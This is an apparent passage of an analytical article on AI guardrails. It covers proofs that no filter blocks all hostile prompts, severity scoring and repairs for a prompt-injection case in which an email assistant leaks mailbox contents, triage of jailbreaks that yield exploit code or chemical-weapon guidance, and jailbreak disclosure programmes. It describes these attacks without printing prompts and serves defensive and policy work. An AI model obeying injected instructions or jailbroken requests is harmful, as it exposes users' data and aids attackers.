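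Vassilev assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A policy deems some prompts unacceptable, and a checker confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The preprint's proof goes like this:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front.
2. Pick a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many unacceptable prompts, it is true that no program of n bits or fewer outputs them.
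3. Now write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker confirms for some prompt that no program of n bits or fewer outputs it, the search program outputs that prompt and stops.
4. The search program is short, because apart from a fixed set of instructions it only has to store n. For a large n, it is shorter than n bits.
5. If it ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output a prompt that no such program can output. It therefore never stops, and the checker can never confirm a statement that is true of infinitely many prompts.

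Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't quite establish it. The checker can't confirm how long a program has to be to print the prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that. A filter that blocked everything would stop every hostile prompt, so the argument must also require that harmless prompts get through.

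Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, state that condition and prove a more exact result about filters on a model's output. A perfect filter would block every forbidden text and allow all others. If the model can produce any finite text, such a filter is possible for decidable policies and for no others. A policy is decidable if some program can always work out whether a given text breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on code that would do something harmful when run is not, because no program can predict what every other program will do. For an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

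Real products limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev extends the theorem to that case, but a length limit leaves finitely many possible texts, so a long enough list could in principle sort them all correctly. Amer and colleagues also accept that perfect filters can exist when outputs have a maximum length. The obstacle is then practical because, as Vassilev points out, nobody has the resources to test every text that fits in a modern model's input.

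Neither result gives a failure rate. A filter could misjudge infinitely many texts and still make a mistake only once a year in ordinary use. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter can't make every output safe if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but the proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt.

Amer and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes a rule about the meaning or effect of text should state what error rate they will tolerate, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. They also conclude that when a rule has to hold every time, controlling actions is better than judging text. In case A, no filter can perfectly enforce "never follow a hostile instruction", but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce "never send mail outside the company". However, this second rule also stops the assistant from answering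 customers.

According to NIST's summary, Vassilev advises continually searching for new hostile prompts, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The random search reported on FAR.AI's leaderboard found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which suggests that this is achievable against some attackers.

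### What each repair does to the score

A company that can't remove the weakness in case A still has four realistic repairs. CVSS 3.1 is convenient for comparing them because its formula is short. The table assumes that data can leave only by email.

| Repair | Answer that changes | New score (was 7.1) | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission to send | Confidentiality, from high to none | 4.3 | Falsify a summary |
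| Block the exit, by allowing mail only to colleagues | Confidentiality, from high to none | 4.3 | Falsify a summary or send a colleague a forged message |
| Make the worker confirm each message | None, because user interaction is already "required" | 7.1 | Rob workers who click "yes" without reading |
| Retrain the injection filter | Attack complexity, from low to high at most | 5.9 | Use an email that the new filter misses |

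The scores for confirmation and filtering are misleading. If workers read every confirmation carefully, that step would prevent nearly all the thefts, yet it leaves the score at 7.1 and lowers the version 4.0 score by only 0.1. A retrained filter can lower the score by 1.2 points even if it only halves the attacker's success rate. In the earlier estimate, the attacker gets two mailboxes from 100 workers, so halving the success rate protects one of them. Removing the permission to send protects both, even if the filter stops working.

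Permissions and exit channels are mostly irrelevant for a jailbreak because the harmful text is the reply itself. The developer can retrain the model or its classifiers, which affects how easily an attacker can use the technique and how many tasks it works on. Restricting the model to users with verified identities would reduce how many people can try it. Capability gain stays the same unless the repair also makes the answers less useful.

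A team should rescore after any change to the facts behind a score. Adding tools, a source of outside text or a memory can raise the harm. A new model version can raise or lower the success rate, and the customer may not notice if the supplier swaps the model behind an unchanged product. The team should also reassess a jailbreak's capability gain when a comparable model comes out. Similarly, under BOD 26-04, taking a system off the public internet lengthens the deadline, and a new KEV entry shortens it.

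### Decisions for the three cases

**Case A.** The company should remove the assistant's permission to send on the day it confirms the finding, or restrict sending to colleagues if people depend on it. Either change takes far less time than training a better filter. The company should then check whether anyone has already used the attack. Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent flaws, as Inside Privacy describes it, agencies preserve evidence before they patch. The company should likewise save the assistant's logs and the suspicious emails before anybody resets the assistant. The supplier should treat the flaw as out-of-cycle, or as immediate if the logs show that attackers are using it. The remaining risk, scored at 4.3, can wait for a scheduled update unless workers make large decisions from the summaries alone.

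**Case B.** The shop doesn't need a security fix. SSVC is a poor guide here because its lowest value for technical impact is "partial", so it has no option for a finding with no impact. Whoever looks after the chatbot's tone can decide whether to spend an afternoon rewording the system prompt to avoid another embarrassing screenshot. The security team should write down one condition for reopening the finding, which is that the chatbot gets access to orders or refunds.

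**Case C.** The developer should first give the same task to other available models. If they can find and exploit the flaw without help, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the fix can wait for the next round of training. If they can't, the provisional level is CJS-3, and the developer should update its classifiers quickly and test reworded versions of the prompt as well as the one in the report. SSVC only partly fits this case because its technical impact question is about the model, which the user never took over. The danger to outsiders therefore counts only under public safety.

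Somebody also has to tell the maintainers of the attacked program about the flaw, because fixing the jailbreak doesn't fix it and the user still has the exploit code. The flaw is an ordinary software vulnerability, which CVSS and SSVC both handle well, and the maintainers' patch will protect more people than the model developer's new classifier.

### Who accepts the report

These decisions can't start until a finding reaches someone who can act on it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) describes what happens to people who report jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. The table gives their account of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Microsoft's published policy added. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

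| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN bounty programme | Accepted applicants only, with a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts and findings |
| Anthropic | CBRN bounty programme | Accepted applicants only, with no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement, publication once both sides agree on timing |
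| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No promise of action |
| Microsoft | Content-related issue | No security severity |

Companies treat injections differently from jailbreaks when the injection causes a conventional security harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which focus on problems such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. An injection that steals the contents of a mailbox looks much more like those problems, and Microsoft rates it Critical or Important in its severity table. So a researcher could probably report case A as a security flaw at most of these companies. The researcher in case C could use an open programme if the model is Fable 5, but might have only a feedback button if it is one of Google's.

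Other researchers have had similar trouble. Futurism reports that some developers didn't reply when Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned them about a universal jailbreak, and others said it was outside the scope of their bounties. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that even when developers listen, they "contest severity, set safeguard update timelines unilaterally" and don't guarantee that they will act. Developers often grade reports against rubrics the researcher can't see, and a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging a report at all, because a written record of a risk could help someone prove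 negligence.

The developers also have reasonable arguments. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims could be true, because blocking a known class quickly doesn't make the model robust against the next one. The article also accepts that secrecy before a fix protects the public. A developer that contests severity isn't always protecting itself, either. Anthropic did find in its tests after the Fable 5 report that weaker models could reproduce the demonstrations, although an outside body should have run those tests.

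Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include those decisions in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and agree on a period of secrecy. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send AI flaw reports to CERT/CC, is an early version of one part of this system. Developers don't have to take part in it. Groups like FAR.AI would gain influence if the proposal were adopted, but it is close to what software companies already accept.

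A clearinghouse would probably find it easier to settle a jailbreak's severity than the deadline for fixing it. An outside expert can check whether a jailbroken model's exploit code works and whether other models can write it, but only the developer can measure how many harmless requests a stricter classifier would block. Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak also blocked harmless requests, and a developer with three days to fix a jailbreak would have little time to reduce that side effect.
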